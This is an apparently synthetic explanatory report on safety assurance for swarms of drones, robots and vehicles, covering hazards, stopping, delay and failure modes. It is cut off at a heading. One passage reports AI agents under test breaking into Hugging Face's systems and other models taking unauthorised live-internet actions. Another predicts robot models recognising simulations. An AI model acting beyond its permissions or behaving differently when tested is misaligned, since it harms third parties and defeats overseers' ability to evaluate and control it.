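# Safety assurance for swarms of robots, drones and vehicles

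## Physical swarms and what safety assurance means

Safety assurance is the planned work of producing and presenting evidence that a system meets its safety requirements. Engineers do it for aircraft, railways and power stations. The systems here are groups of AI-controlled machines that share physical space, such as drones over a field, robots on a warehouse floor or driverless cars in a city. Assuring a group is harder than assuring its members individually, because machines that are each safe on their own can still cause harm when they operate together.

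An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle. Its body has weight and a battery that runs down, and it can hit things. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines the related term "physical AI" as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. The paper distinguishes physical AI from embodied AI, though some engineers use the terms interchangeably.

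A swarm is a group of embodied agents whose collective behaviour arises from local decisions and interactions, without a central controller. A fleet is a group that shares an operator, software or a central coordinator. In this report, "physical swarm" covers both where the difference does not matter.

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions between members and that nobody programmed into any one of them. Suppose that ten delivery robots are each designed to stop when something comes within a metre, and tests confirm that each one does. All ten then reach the same corridor, stop for one another and block a fire exit, although every robot has followed its rule. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* that in most engineering an emergent property is a bug to fix. Swarm designers, however,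 want emergence and rely on it to get the job done. The same mechanism that spreads searchers evenly over a hillside can also cause a blockage like the one in the corridor.

### From central to local control

Drone light shows are at the centrally controlled end of the scale. The operator plans every aircraft's path before take-off. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence think tank, calls such shows "entirely pre-programmed". Part of the safety work is therefore easy, because a computer can check in advance that no two planned positions are too close. The remaining danger is that an aircraft leaves its path, and shows have had accidents.

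Warehouse robots are usually the next example. Central software assigns their jobs and routes, and each robot has sensors that stop it before it hits an obstacle. Some developers have given the robots more local control. In *Swarm robotics*, an explainer from the Singaporean government agency HTX, Giam (2025) mentions a successful test at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany of swarm vehicles for sorting and moving goods.

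With supervised drones, one person is in charge of several aircraft that fly themselves. DRONELIFE, a trade news site, reported in February 2026 that Titan Protection, a security company in Kansas City, had won approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration for one remote pilot to oversee up to four automated drones. RUSI says one person can now control 100. Much of the gap between what the regulator allowed Titan to do and what the technology can do is a matter of assurance.

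A robotaxi fleet combines local and central control. Each car steers and brakes using its own sensors, but the company decides which car collects which passenger and sends the same software to all of them. It is therefore better to ask who makes each decision than whether the whole system is centralised. The shared software also exposes the fleet to common-cause failure, in which one event or shared defect makes many members fail together.

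The British Army's recent trial is harder to classify. Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, reported in September 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft. Two industry teams had supplied options for the test bed, one led by BlueBear, a Saab company, and the other by the software firm Applied Intuition, which headed a consortium. In a written answer to Parliament, reported by Forces News, a minister said that the first phase, which developed the test bed, ended in April 2026 and that the test bed had since gone into the field.

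On 28 April, a reporter for the defence publisher Janes watched the Applied Intuition team fly eight quadcopters near Usk in Wales. According to Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026), staff directed the mission from an operations room in a shipping container and from a vehicle closer to the notional front. Each aircraft had its own human pilot, which the company described as a safety requirement for the day that it would not repeat in real operations.

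With those eight pilots assigned one to each aircraft, even an uneventful April flight would be weak evidence of how safely the software would operate alone. Dstl's release doesn't give the number of collisions, near misses or pilot takeovers over the eight weeks, and neither account explains which decisions the aircraft make among themselves. An Army brigadier quoted by Dstl describes "true swarms" as groups of robots "commanded as collaborative groups". A centrally coordinated fleet would also meet that description, so on the public evidence "fleet" is the more cautious term for the aircraft in the trial.

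Robots at the local end choose their next move from what they sense nearby and perhaps from messages sent by their neighbours. Giam lists three features that published definitions of a swarm tend to share: it has no central controller, it can grow or shrink in number, and its members interact only with those closest to them. Winfield and colleagues consider robustness the main attraction, since a swarm can lose members and carry on. Decentralised control does remove the controller as a single point of failure. But they overstate the benefit when they add that it leaves no common-mode failure point, because they also say that the robots in a swarm are typically identical, and identical robots have the same bugs.

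### Why a thousand drones may not be a swarm

Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet put a robot swarm to commercial use, although companies were already flying light shows with a thousand drones or more. These shows are not swarms under the paper's definition, which requires the collective behaviour to come from local interactions between the robots and their surroundings. Light-show drones follow fixed paths rather than positioning themselves by watching their neighbours. The definition does not depend on the number of machines, so eight drones that divide up a search among themselves would count.

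Other sources use the term more loosely. RUSI describes swarms as the software, firmware and hardware that let one operator control many platforms, and says that "single operator, multi-platform" is the best name for current technology. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, argues that the concept of swarm robotics needs refining in 2026, because cheap robots are no longer limited in ability and can now perceive and decide a good deal for themselves.

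The label "swarm" matters less to a safety claim than the record behind it. Years of drone light shows provide evidence about keeping aircraft on planned paths, and robotaxi mileage provides evidence about cars that individually handle ordinary traffic. Neither is strong evidence about groups whose members work out their movements together. A buyer who hears that a "swarm" has a good safety record needs to know how central or local its control was during the operations on which that record is based.

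### The vocabulary of assurance

Safety concerns harm from accidents, faults and bad design, while security concerns deliberate attacks. The two overlap in a physical swarm, since someone who takes over a drone can fly it into another one. Winfield and colleagues build on ten questions by Hunt and Hauert, two researchers in swarm robotics. Seven concern the swarm as a whole and three the single robot. Several of the questions come in pairs. One pair is about whether an individual robot can cause physical harm and whether the swarm's emergent behaviour can. Another is about whether someone can hack a robot and whether someone can subvert the behaviour of the group. An attacker might subvert the group without hacking any robot, for instance by placing obstacles that the robots react to.

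A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as two drones closing on each other with too little room to turn. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The two drones present the same hazard over an empty field as over a crowd, but the risk is far greater over the crowd. The British standard BS 8611, a guide to ethical robot design, makes a similar distinction. Under the standard, anything that could cause ethical harm counts as an ethical hazard. The ethical risk is how likely that harm is, judged by how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. Winfield and colleagues find that the standard's method works unchanged for swarms, provided that assessors apply it to the individual robot and again to the group.

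Verification checks whether the engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the specification was right. If the specification requires drones to stay two metres apart and measurements show that they do, verification has succeeded. If the drones then fly low over spectators because nobody wrote a rule about people on the ground, validation has failed. The ten delivery robots fail in the same way, because each robot met its specification but the specification didn't cover how ten of them might affect a corridor. Swarms are especially prone to this failure because engineers write rules for individual members, while the behaviour that affects the public is that of the whole group.

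A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The conditions, known as operating conditions, are the places, weather, crowding, radio environment and other circumstances for which the operator claims safety. Stripped to three lines, an invented case for a small drone trial might read:

- Claim: eight drones can fly over this fenced field, in winds below eight metres a second, without injuring anyone.
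- Argument: nobody is inside the fence during a flight, and any drone that strays towards the fence lands before it gets there.
- Evidence: gate records for every flight, and 200 test flights in which a drone at full speed, in the strongest permitted wind, headed for the fence and landed inside it.

The layout lets a critic find weak points in the argument. Here the tests sent one drone at a time towards the fence. If all eight lose their satellite position at the same moment, they may all fail to detect that the fence is near, and the 200 successful single landings did not test for that. The team would have to test the shared failure, show that the drones can detect the fence without satellites, or narrow the claim.

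### A research programme on guarantees at scale

A three-year project at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon University and the National University of Singapore is studying how much of such an argument could rest on mathematical proof for a group of hundreds. Pappas (2026) announced it for Penn's engineering school on 20 March 2026 in *A New Swarm AI Project Takes on Safety at Scale*. Rahul Mangharam, who runs the school's Safe Autonomous Systems Lab (xLAB), leads the project and is asking how to make such systems safe with one another and for people. Penn works on the foundations of safe distributed decision-making, Singapore on algorithms and Carnegie Mellon on large physical demonstrations.

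HTX, Singapore's homeland technology agency, sponsors the project, and the Singaporean defence and engineering company ST Engineering helps lead it. Penn's announcement mentions disaster response, transport and failing infrastructure, while Giam's account for HTX, a year earlier, describes joint studies with the same three universities on "dual-use" AI, both for operating swarms and for countering them. That interest fits the problem the project chose, games between opposing teams. Pappas gives examples of ten agents against ten and 300 against 1,000. Each agent has to infer the goals of the others, whether human or machine, and coordinate with its own side without a central controller.

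Mangharam wants the algorithms to include provable guarantees that hold as the groups grow. Such a guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the system never enters a dangerous state. Larger groups make the assumptions harder to meet and require more computing. Twenty machines form 190 pairs that might collide, and 1,300 machines form 844,350. Mangharam told The Daily Pennsylvanian, the university's student newspaper, that most algorithms "don't scale beyond a single digit number of agents"; a colleague said the project aims for hundreds to thousands.

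Work from outside the project supports him, at least for planners that account for every machine at once. *A Game-Theoretic MPC Planner for Cooperative and Adversarial Drone Coordination* (Bouček and Flídr, 2026) describes a planner that predicts the drones' movements two seconds ahead and adjusts each drone's plan in turn against the plans of the others. A new plan is due every tenth of a second, but the planner needed 0.411 seconds for a pursuit game with five drones, even after a simplification that reduces the number of choices. The flight simulations paused while it computed. The timings come from general-purpose solver software on one thread of a desktop processor, so faster code would help. The planner is also given every drone's position and objective at the start, whereas agents in the Penn project's games have to infer the others' objectives.

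The project is a research programme, and its existence is not evidence that large swarms are safe. In mid-November 2026, xLAB's front page showed work on drone racing, autonomous forklifts and legged robots, but no results from the swarm project. A search for papers that name the project found none, though some may exist.

The nearest published result is from Johns Hopkins and Princeton, and Haimin Hu, a former xLAB researcher, is a co-author. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies games between two robots, each with a safety filter, a component that changes or blocks a planned command when it would break a safety condition. It proves that a perfect filter need not make a robot easier to beat, as long as the opponent also keeps to safe moves. An attacker with drones to spare may make unsafe moves. The experiments also use a learned approximation of the perfect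 filter, and they involve only two robots, far fewer than 1,300.

### The order of the work

To assure the safety of a physical swarm, a team first identifies the hazards for single machines and for the group. It turns these hazards into measurable limits for the whole group, such as a minimum distance between any two members. Engineers then design control that keeps the machines within those limits, and check in the field that it still does so when radio messages are lost or late. They then test collective behaviour, because machines that each work correctly can still behave unsafely as a group.

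The team next plans for failure and attack. It chooses a fallback action, such as hovering, landing or pulling over, for a machine that can no longer continue safely. It also works out what the other machines do when one starts sending false information. The team can assemble the safety case for a regulator only after these steps. In practice, it has to return to earlier work when a test reveals a hazard missing from the first list, and review the limits, the control design and the tests that support them.

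## What changes when the agents have bodies

A software agent is an AI system that acts through programs, for example by editing files, running code, sending messages or calling online services. Its developers can usually test it on a copy of the real system, keep backups and stop it if something goes wrong. These precautions work less well, or not at all, once the agent controls a machine. *Physical AI* attributes this to the fact that digital agents mainly change information, while physical agents change the state of physical things, so developers have to check what actually happened as well as which command the agent issued. For groups of machines, six differences matter most.

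### Many physical effects are permanent

Coding agents work in unusually forgiving conditions. Version control records each change they make, tests catch some of their mistakes, and engineers can often revert a bad edit. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) find no general physical equivalent of restoring a software snapshot. A warehouse robot can put a misplaced box back but can't undo an injury to someone's hand.

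Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that each physical action changes the environment and what the robot observes next, so unnoticed errors in a plan can compound as later steps build on them.

Noticing them is harder than in software. When a program finishes, it returns an exit code, a number that reports success or failure. A gripper that closes on a cup returns nothing of the kind, and it may have closed on air. To fill this gap, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, built a system called Thea, in which a separate evaluator judges the result each time the robot handles an object. They also worked out how much such an evaluator helps. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, α the chance that the evaluator judges an attempt correctly, and k the number of attempts allowed. The chance of completing the step,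 with the evaluator accepting a real success, is then

pα(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

and r is the chance that the evaluator calls for another attempt. Take a task of ten steps with p = 0.85. Without an evaluator, the robot completes all ten about 20% of the time. With five attempts allowed per step, a perfect evaluator raises this to 99.9%, and one that is right nine times in ten raises it to 82%.

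The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. That is reasonable if the gripper missed the cup, but not if it knocked the cup off the table. Wang and colleagues regard their estimate as conservative because a good system would adapt after each failure, but adapting doesn't help if the first failure broke the cup. The evaluator also misses some failures. In the example, 15% of attempts fail and the evaluator misses a tenth of those, so 1.5% of all attempts are failures counted as successes. Where a failure could injure someone, the system has to check an action before taking it.

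### Stopping is an action too

A developer can suspend a program and later resume it from the same state, but stopping a robot, drone or vehicle can cause harm. A drone falls if its motors stop. At a height of 50 metres, a one-kilogram drone has about 490 joules of potential energy, compared with 50 joules of kinetic energy when it flies at 10 metres per second. Air resistance absorbs some of the potential energy during the fall, but the drone can still hit harder than it would in a collision at flying speed. Hovering only postpones the landing, because it drains the battery. A driverless car that brakes to a halt may avoid a collision but then block an ambulance.

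*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that proposes a framework for judging whether robots are fit to deploy, concludes that no response is safe for every machine in every state. An immediate stop may be safe for a stationary robot arm but not for a robot that is balancing or carrying a person. The survey therefore recommends that a system accept a task only if it has enough energy both to finish and to recover safely.

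This adds a failure mode in which the safety measure causes the accident, and it makes the stop function harder to verify. The team has to show that the machine can stop safely from any state it may reach in its operating conditions, and pressing the button and watching one machine stop doesn't show that. In a group, one drone's landing spot may lie under another's path, and ten drones landing at once need ten clear spots. The people harmed by a bad stop may have had nothing to do with the original fault, like the patient in the ambulance.

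Switching off a whole fleet can also be slow. In a post announcing the new research organisation Convergent Robotics on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson warn that it may require physical interventions across many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would let the operator stop the machines remotely, but it would also give attackers a way in.

### A correct answer can arrive too late

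Suppose a message is half a second old when it arrives. In a software workflow, it might report that a manager has approved an invoice. The approval still stands, so the payment program can act on it. If someone has changed the invoice in the meantime, the program can compare version numbers and reject the outdated approval.

Suppose a drone flying at 10 m/s sends its position to another drone, and the message is half a second old when it arrives. The sender is by then 5 metres from the reported position. If the receiver is flying towards it at the same speed, the gap between them has shrunk by 10 metres since the sender measured its position. The receiver could correctly plan a path that stays two metres clear of the reported position and still hit the sender.

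Engineers can reduce the error caused by message delay by adding the drone's velocity and the time of measurement to the message, so that the receiver can estimate where the drone is now. This works well if the drone's velocity has not changed. If the message is half a second old and the drone began to brake at 5 m/s² just after the measurement, the estimate is wrong by ½ × 5 × 0.5², or about 0.6 metres, and the receiver cannot detect this error from the message.

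The radio is only one source of delay. *PhyAI* (2026), a paper on running robot models in real time, adds up the time for sensing, data transfer, queueing, computing and passing the command to the motor controller. A faster processor shortens the computing time but not the time for sensing or passing on the command. In one set of simulated tests, *vla.cpp* (2026) reports median computing times of 353 to 457 milliseconds for vision-language-action models, which are large AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The controllers that keep a drone level run far faster, so these times are relevant only where such a model chooses the drone's movements.

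In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affected simulated robot arms working with objects that moved at 0.1 m/s, far below walking pace. A delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. The arm acted on outdated observations, and in the usual mode of operation it also paused while the model computed.

The picture a robot acts on can be older than the computing delay, because these models plan several movements at a time and the robot carries out the later ones without looking again. If the robot executes H movements per plan and computing takes as long as L movements, the average age of the picture is (H − 1)/2 + L movements. With five movements of 50 milliseconds each and a delay of 100 milliseconds, the average is 200 milliseconds, during which the object moves 2 centimetres. Wen and colleagues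 chose models that almost never failed when the objects stood still, so the fall in success is good evidence that delay can make otherwise competent models fail. But they counted failed tasks, and their figures can't be converted into a collision rate for drones.

Better design recovers some of the loss. The model in *DynamicVLA* (2026) plans 20 control steps at a time, and the robot discards those that have expired by the time the plan is ready. Computing a plan normally takes about six steps. Performance held up with up to four extra steps of delay. Beyond that it declined, because the robot ran out of planned movements before the next plan arrived.

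The assurer therefore has to measure the delay along the whole path from sensor to motor, including the slowest cases, because a single late command can cause a crash even when the average delay is short. Safeguards may not catch the problem. Feng and colleagues cite studies in which small timing disturbances made robots deviate without triggering their fail-safe mechanisms. The consequences depend on speed, and a robot moving at 0.1 m/s travels only 5 centimetres during a half-second delay.

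### Members see the same scene differently

A coding agent can read the files it works on completely and exactly. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a robot, which has to build its picture of its surroundings from partial, momentary views. Each robot in a group builds a different picture.

Many methods for planning a group's movements assume that all the robots share the same observations. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (2024) examines what happens when they don't. Each robot calculates the best joint plan from its own information and carries out its part. Robots with different observations may choose different plans, and their combined actions may be unsafe.

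Two robots meeting in a warehouse aisle might have a rule to keep right if the aisle is clear and to let the eastbound robot go first if something narrows it. If the eastbound robot sees a pallet on its side, it moves into the middle. The westbound robot can't see the pallet, so it keeps right and drives into a space too narrow for both. Both have followed the rule, and an investigator who checked each robot's decision against its own sensor data would find no error.

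To reveal this fault, testers have to give the two robots different views, so running one robot through the aisle a thousand times would not be enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that extra sensors may share a clock, a calibration procedure, a power supply or training data, and so be wrong together. They therefore help less than the same number of independent sensors would.

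A mistake can spread further in a fleet than in a swarm. A fleet's central coordinator can merge all the machines' views into one map, which removes many of their disagreements, but a mistake in the map misleads every machine that uses it. In a swarm the disagreements remain, but one member's misreading may affect only its neighbours.

### Machines affect one another without messages

The ten delivery robots that blocked a fire exit could have done so without exchanging messages. A drone can push air down onto the one below, hide a landmark from another's camera or occupy the only landing pad. Software agents also interfere with one another, for instance by changing the same file or overloading a server. Their developers can prevent this by giving each agent its own copy of the file or cutting its network connection, but robots working in the same corridor have to share it.

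A log of messages is an incomplete record of how the group interacted, so testers need the position of every machine over time. They also have to run the machines together, because separate tests may rest on incompatible assumptions, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out. For example, each delivery robot may have passed its tests on the assumption that whatever blocks its path will soon move away.

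The harm can reach people and machines outside the network, such as a cyclist or another company's drone, so the survey recommends that each machine's immediate protection against collisions work without messages from the others or agreement across the group.

### Nobody can copy the deployment site exactly

Testers can run a software agent in a virtual machine and return it to the same state after every trial. If the system is closed, the copy can match the original in every respect that affects the result, but a simulated hillside or warehouse always leaves something out. Feng and colleagues note that simulators commonly assume well-calibrated sensors, constant delays, motors that respond predictably and simple contact between objects. Simulators also reset after each trial, so a drone that hits a simulated tree reappears undamaged. A team that counts this as a recovery will overstate how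 well the real drone copes.

Real trials are slow and expensive, and Alt and colleagues note that testers can't ethically stage many of the dangerous situations they most need to study. The post also predicts that advanced robot models will learn to recognise simulations, which would make good behaviour in simulation less informative. It bases this prediction on experience with language models and gives no measurements from robots.

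Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, contrast AI models, which developers revise within days or weeks, with certified machines, which stay in service for years. Partial upgrades can leave a fleet with a mixture of versions, so the deployed group may differ from the one the team tested.

Some combinations of weather, crowding and wear will first occur during operation, possibly with the public present. Zhu and Cai recommend giving a system more freedom in stages, starting with simulation, then hardware trials with harmless materials and conservative limits, then supervised work, and finally tests with deliberate faults. Staging limits the harm from surprises, but each stage supports safety claims only about conditions like those already tested.

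### How a digital fault becomes physical harm

Feng and colleagues divide an embodied system into four layers:

- The physical interaction layer contains the sensors, motors, power supply and low-level communication.
- The system and middleware layer contains the operating system, the drivers and the software that carries messages between the robot's programs.
- The algorithm and decision layer handles perception, planning and control, including any large AI models.
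- The cloud, edge and data layer supplies updates, training data and other remote services.

If a construction company's server sends its drones a map that omits a new crane, the planning software may route a drone through the crane. The middleware then delivers correctly formatted commands, and the motors carry them out. Unless a sensor detects the crane in time, the drone hits it, even though three of the four layers worked as designed. Faults can also start in the bottom layer. Glare on a camera may lead the perception software to report an obstacle that isn't there, making the drone brake sharply. In the middleware, a drifting clock can pair a current camera image with an old position. Attackers can exploit the same weaknesses.

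The survey traces these routes through published experiments. It doesn't estimate how often faults follow them, and it describes its example chains as illustrative. Its diagrams also show a fault spreading only through the layers of a single system, but in a group, a fault can also spread from one body to another. When the first drone brakes for the imaginary obstacle, the drone behind has to brake to avoid hitting it. Common-cause failure is even faster, since one bad map on a shared server reaches every machine in the fleet.

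Developers of chatbots train and filter their models to refuse harmful requests, but Feng and colleagues point out that these text checks don't establish whether an action respects the limits of the robot's body or surroundings. For a drone, the instruction "Fly to the charging pad by the shortest route" contains nothing objectionable. The flight is safe over an empty yard, dangerous if a worker is on a ladder in the way, and perhaps impossible with a heavy load and a weak battery. Alt and colleagues add that some models can identify a risk in the abstract and still fail to act safely in a concrete situation.

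A safety filter on a machine's motion needs the machine's position, speed and load, its distance from people, and the age of these data. In a group, the filter also has to account for neighbouring machines, since a move that is safe for one drone may leave another with no safe move. Text checks are still useful for judging the purpose of an instruction, because even a filter that prevents every collision would allow a drone to follow someone home.

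### Software agents also do lasting harm

The difference between agents with bodies and software agents is easy to exaggerate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

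Restoring a server from a backup doesn't retrieve information that someone has copied. Isolation works only if the developers set it up correctly. Zhu and Cai describe a separate report from the AI company Anthropic about models that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests. In some cases an outside contractor's test environment was misconfigured, and in others the environment had internet access by design.

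Zhu and Cai say the important distinction for web agents is between systems that testers can reset and live systems where actions affect other people. An agent that cancels a stranger's booking is acting in a live system, as is a robot in a hospital. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) also treats web agents and embodied agents together, because the side effects of both can build up over a long task. It recommends narrow, temporary permissions for each. A robot might be allowed to move at most 0.2 metres at no more than 0.1 m/s, and a web agent to read pages only from approved sites.

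### Where bodies make assurance easier

A drone with a top speed of 10 m/s and a 20-minute battery can travel at most 12 kilometres in still air, whatever its software does. The safety team can draw a circle with that radius on a map and find out who lives inside it. They can't draw a similar circle for a software agent with an internet connection, because it can reach a server on another continent in less than a second.

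Operators can also count their machines, because today's drones can't build more drones, while a program can start copies of itself almost at once. Alt and colleagues present self-replicating robots as an extreme case. A fixed number of machines limits how many a faulty update can affect, but it doesn't slow the update's spread to all of them, because the software inside them copies as easily as any other.

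Designers can reduce harm with mechanical features that keep working when the software is wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* mentions light moving parts, rounded surfaces, flexible structures and mechanical stops. Reducing a robot's total weight also helps, because a 250-gram drone has a quarter of the kinetic energy of a one-kilogram drone at the same speed.

People assuring the safety of physical machines can also draw on decades of engineering work. Feng and colleagues trace it from IEC 61508, a standard for preventing harm from hardware and software faults, and ISO 10218, for industrial robots, to ISO/TS 15066, which tabulates how much force and pressure the human body can tolerate from a robot working alongside it. The harm done by a misleading email seems harder to quantify in this way.

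Existing standards and methods cover only part of the problem. Alt and colleagues object that the standards aim mainly to prevent forceful collisions and do little to address a robot handing a knife to a toddler. They consider driverless cars the best-developed branch, but its methods centre on avoiding contact, which suits drones and vehicles better than robots that have to handle objects. Newer standards, such as UL 4600 for autonomous products, deal with unsafe decisions that occur without any malfunction, but Feng and colleagues describe this area as the least codified.

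### Which differences are of kind

Two of the six differences are of kind, not degree. One is stopping, because a suspended program stays as it is but a drone in the air has to keep acting until it lands. A slow wheeled robot on a level floor is more like the suspended program, which is one reason simple stop rules work fairly well in warehouses. The other difference is shared space, because developers can isolate software agents from one another but not machines that have to work in the same place. Better software practice won't solve either problem, so the team needs evidence that the machines can stop safely from each state and evidence from running them together.

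Software agents also take actions that can't be undone, act on outdated information and have uncertain knowledge of the world. A leaked secret can't be made secret again, a trading program can lose money on a price that is milliseconds old, and the copies of a distributed database can disagree. Embodied agents face these problems more often, and their mistakes can kill people directly. Familiar remedies such as time stamps, narrow permissions and independent checks still apply, with limits that depend on the machines' speed and weight.

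Whether a robot's test environment is harder to copy than a software agent's depends on the software. Testers can duplicate a closed system exactly, but they can't do the same for a city street or the live internet. In this respect, an agent with open internet access is more like a robotaxi than like a program in a sealed virtual machine.

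## Finding the hazards and setting limits for the whole swarm

A team later tests mainly for the hazards on its first list, so a hazard missing from that list may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) is a reasonable place to start. It lists ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before they deploy a swarm outside the laboratory. The table paraphrases these questions, and its last column distinguishes single robots from the swarm as a whole, as Winfield and colleagues do.

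| | Question | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this an ethical use of a swarm? | Swarm |
| 2 | Does it comply with the laws and regulations that apply where it will work? | Swarm |
| 3 | Can someone analyse the swarm's failures? | Swarm |
| 4 | Can users step in to prevent unwanted behaviour? | Swarm |
| 5 | Can one robot physically harm people, animals or the environment? | Robot |
| 6 | Can the emergent behaviour do so? | Swarm |
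| 7 | Can one robot's behaviour make the operation unsafe? | Robot |
| 8 | Can a failure of the emergent behaviour make it unsafe? | Swarm |
| 9 | Can someone hack one robot? | Robot |
| 10 | Can someone subvert the emergent behaviour? | Swarm |

Collective behaviour can cause harm when it works as intended (question 6), for example when search drones spread out evenly over a hillside and one crosses a road at head height. It can also cause harm when it breaks down (question 8), for example when the same drones bunch together and collide. Tests of one robot can answer much of questions 5, 7 and 9, but the other questions require studying the whole group. Hunt and Hauert call their checklist preliminary, and it doesn't include a method for answering the questions or a threshold for an acceptable answer.

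### How one robot's fault spreads

Suppose a robot's wheel motor seizes in a corridor, the robots behind it stop, and the queue grows until it blocks a fire exit. In *AERoS*, a process for assuring the safety of emergent behaviour, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe failures that spread this way from one robot to its neighbourhood and then to the whole swarm. They warn that such a chain is a simplification, because real sequences are hard to divide into separate events and causes. They therefore state the safety requirements for the swarm as a whole. A limit on blocked exits, for example, applies whether the trouble began with a motor, a radio or a crowd.

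Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to find out which faults start such chains. They list the ways each part can fail and work out what each failure does to the system. Winfield and Nembrini applied the method to a robot swarm in 2006, and *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, by Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, summarises the results. The robots in the study surround an object, which might represent a chemical hazard. Each robot regularly broadcasts its presence by radio and turns back if it is losing contact with the others.

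The analysis covers six faults: failure of the motors, the radio, the collision-avoidance sensors, the sensor that detects the object, the control system, and the whole robot. The researchers checked each fault against five collective behaviours, such as staying together and avoiding obstacles. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, six had a serious effect, and nine had effects the researchers considered minor.

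The serious effect is "anchoring", which happens when a robot's motors fail while its radio still works. The robot goes on broadcasting, so its neighbours treat it as a member and stay near it. A completely dead robot harms the swarm least, because it goes silent and the others drive round it as they would any obstacle.

"Serious" here means harmful to the task. The nine minor combinations include robots that get lost and robots that hit obstacles, and in a public building the obstacle may be a child. A safety team can reuse the list of faults but has to reassess each fault's severity by who could get hurt. The team also needs to know how often each fault occurs, because a count of combinations doesn't measure risk.

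### Why a half-failed robot can be worse than a dead one

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) measured anchoring with ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The robots had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon, but none of them could sense its direction. Each could tell only whether the beacon was shining on it or another robot was in the way. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. The method needed at least five robots to work.

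The researchers then made robots fail and timed how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of them.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear (ten runs each) |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors failed | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors failed | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six runs |

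One robot that stopped working entirely delayed the swarm by about a minute, well within the ordinary variation between runs, while one with failed motors delayed it by about nine minutes. With two robots whose motors had failed, the swarm broke down completely in four runs out of ten, and in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

The effect depends on robots being attracted to one another. Light-show drones follow fixed paths and wouldn't gather round a faulty neighbour. Where robots follow one another or try to stay close, testers should include partly broken robots, because a swarm copes more easily with one that is switched off. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), a paper on predicting faults in robot swarms, cites earlier evidence that partly failed robots can significantly degrade a swarm and that designers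 therefore need active measures to counter them.

### How many members can fail

Engineers call a group that needs at least k of its N members a k-out-of-N system. If each robot works with probability r, and the robots fail independently, the chance that enough of them work is

R = Σ C(N, i) rⁱ(1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. Take five search drones, of which at least four have to finish, and give each a 90% chance of finishing. The chance that all five finish is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%. The chance that exactly four finish is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 32.8%. The group therefore succeeds about 92% of the time.

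Bjerknes and Winfield let r fall with time t as e^(−t/M), where M is the average time before a robot fails. They had no systematic failure data for their own robots, so they set M at eight hours, a figure from a two-year study of 13 robots from three manufacturers. For a swarm of ten robots that needs at least five working, the formula gives a reliability of 99.5% after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 and 71% after 300.

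Adding spare robots makes matters worse in this swarm, because a larger group is both wider and slower. Its diameter grows with the square root of the number of robots, N, and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time it needs to get clear of a failed robot grows in proportion to N. Ten robots took 879 seconds, so 40 would take nearly an hour. Bjerknes and Winfield assume that the swarm can free itself only while at least 90% of its robots work. The chance that at least 36 of the 40 are still working after that hour is only about a half.

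Better robots help a good deal. If M rises from eight hours to 24, the largest swarm with 90% reliability grows from about 20 robots to about 70. These sizes are rough, because the calculation extrapolates from ten robots and treats every failure as the motor-only kind. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which one anchoring robot is enough to stop the swarm:

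R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

Here p₁ is the chance that only a robot's motors fail, and p₆ is the chance that the robot fails completely. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, reliability is highest at three or four robots, which is too few for the collective behaviour in the beacon experiment to appear.

These calculations concern whether the swarm finishes its task, but for many hazards a single failure is enough to cause harm. If each drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling during a show, the chance that at least one of 500 falls is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. Spare drones may keep the display complete, but each one adds to the risk that a drone falls on someone.

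### Faults that every member shares

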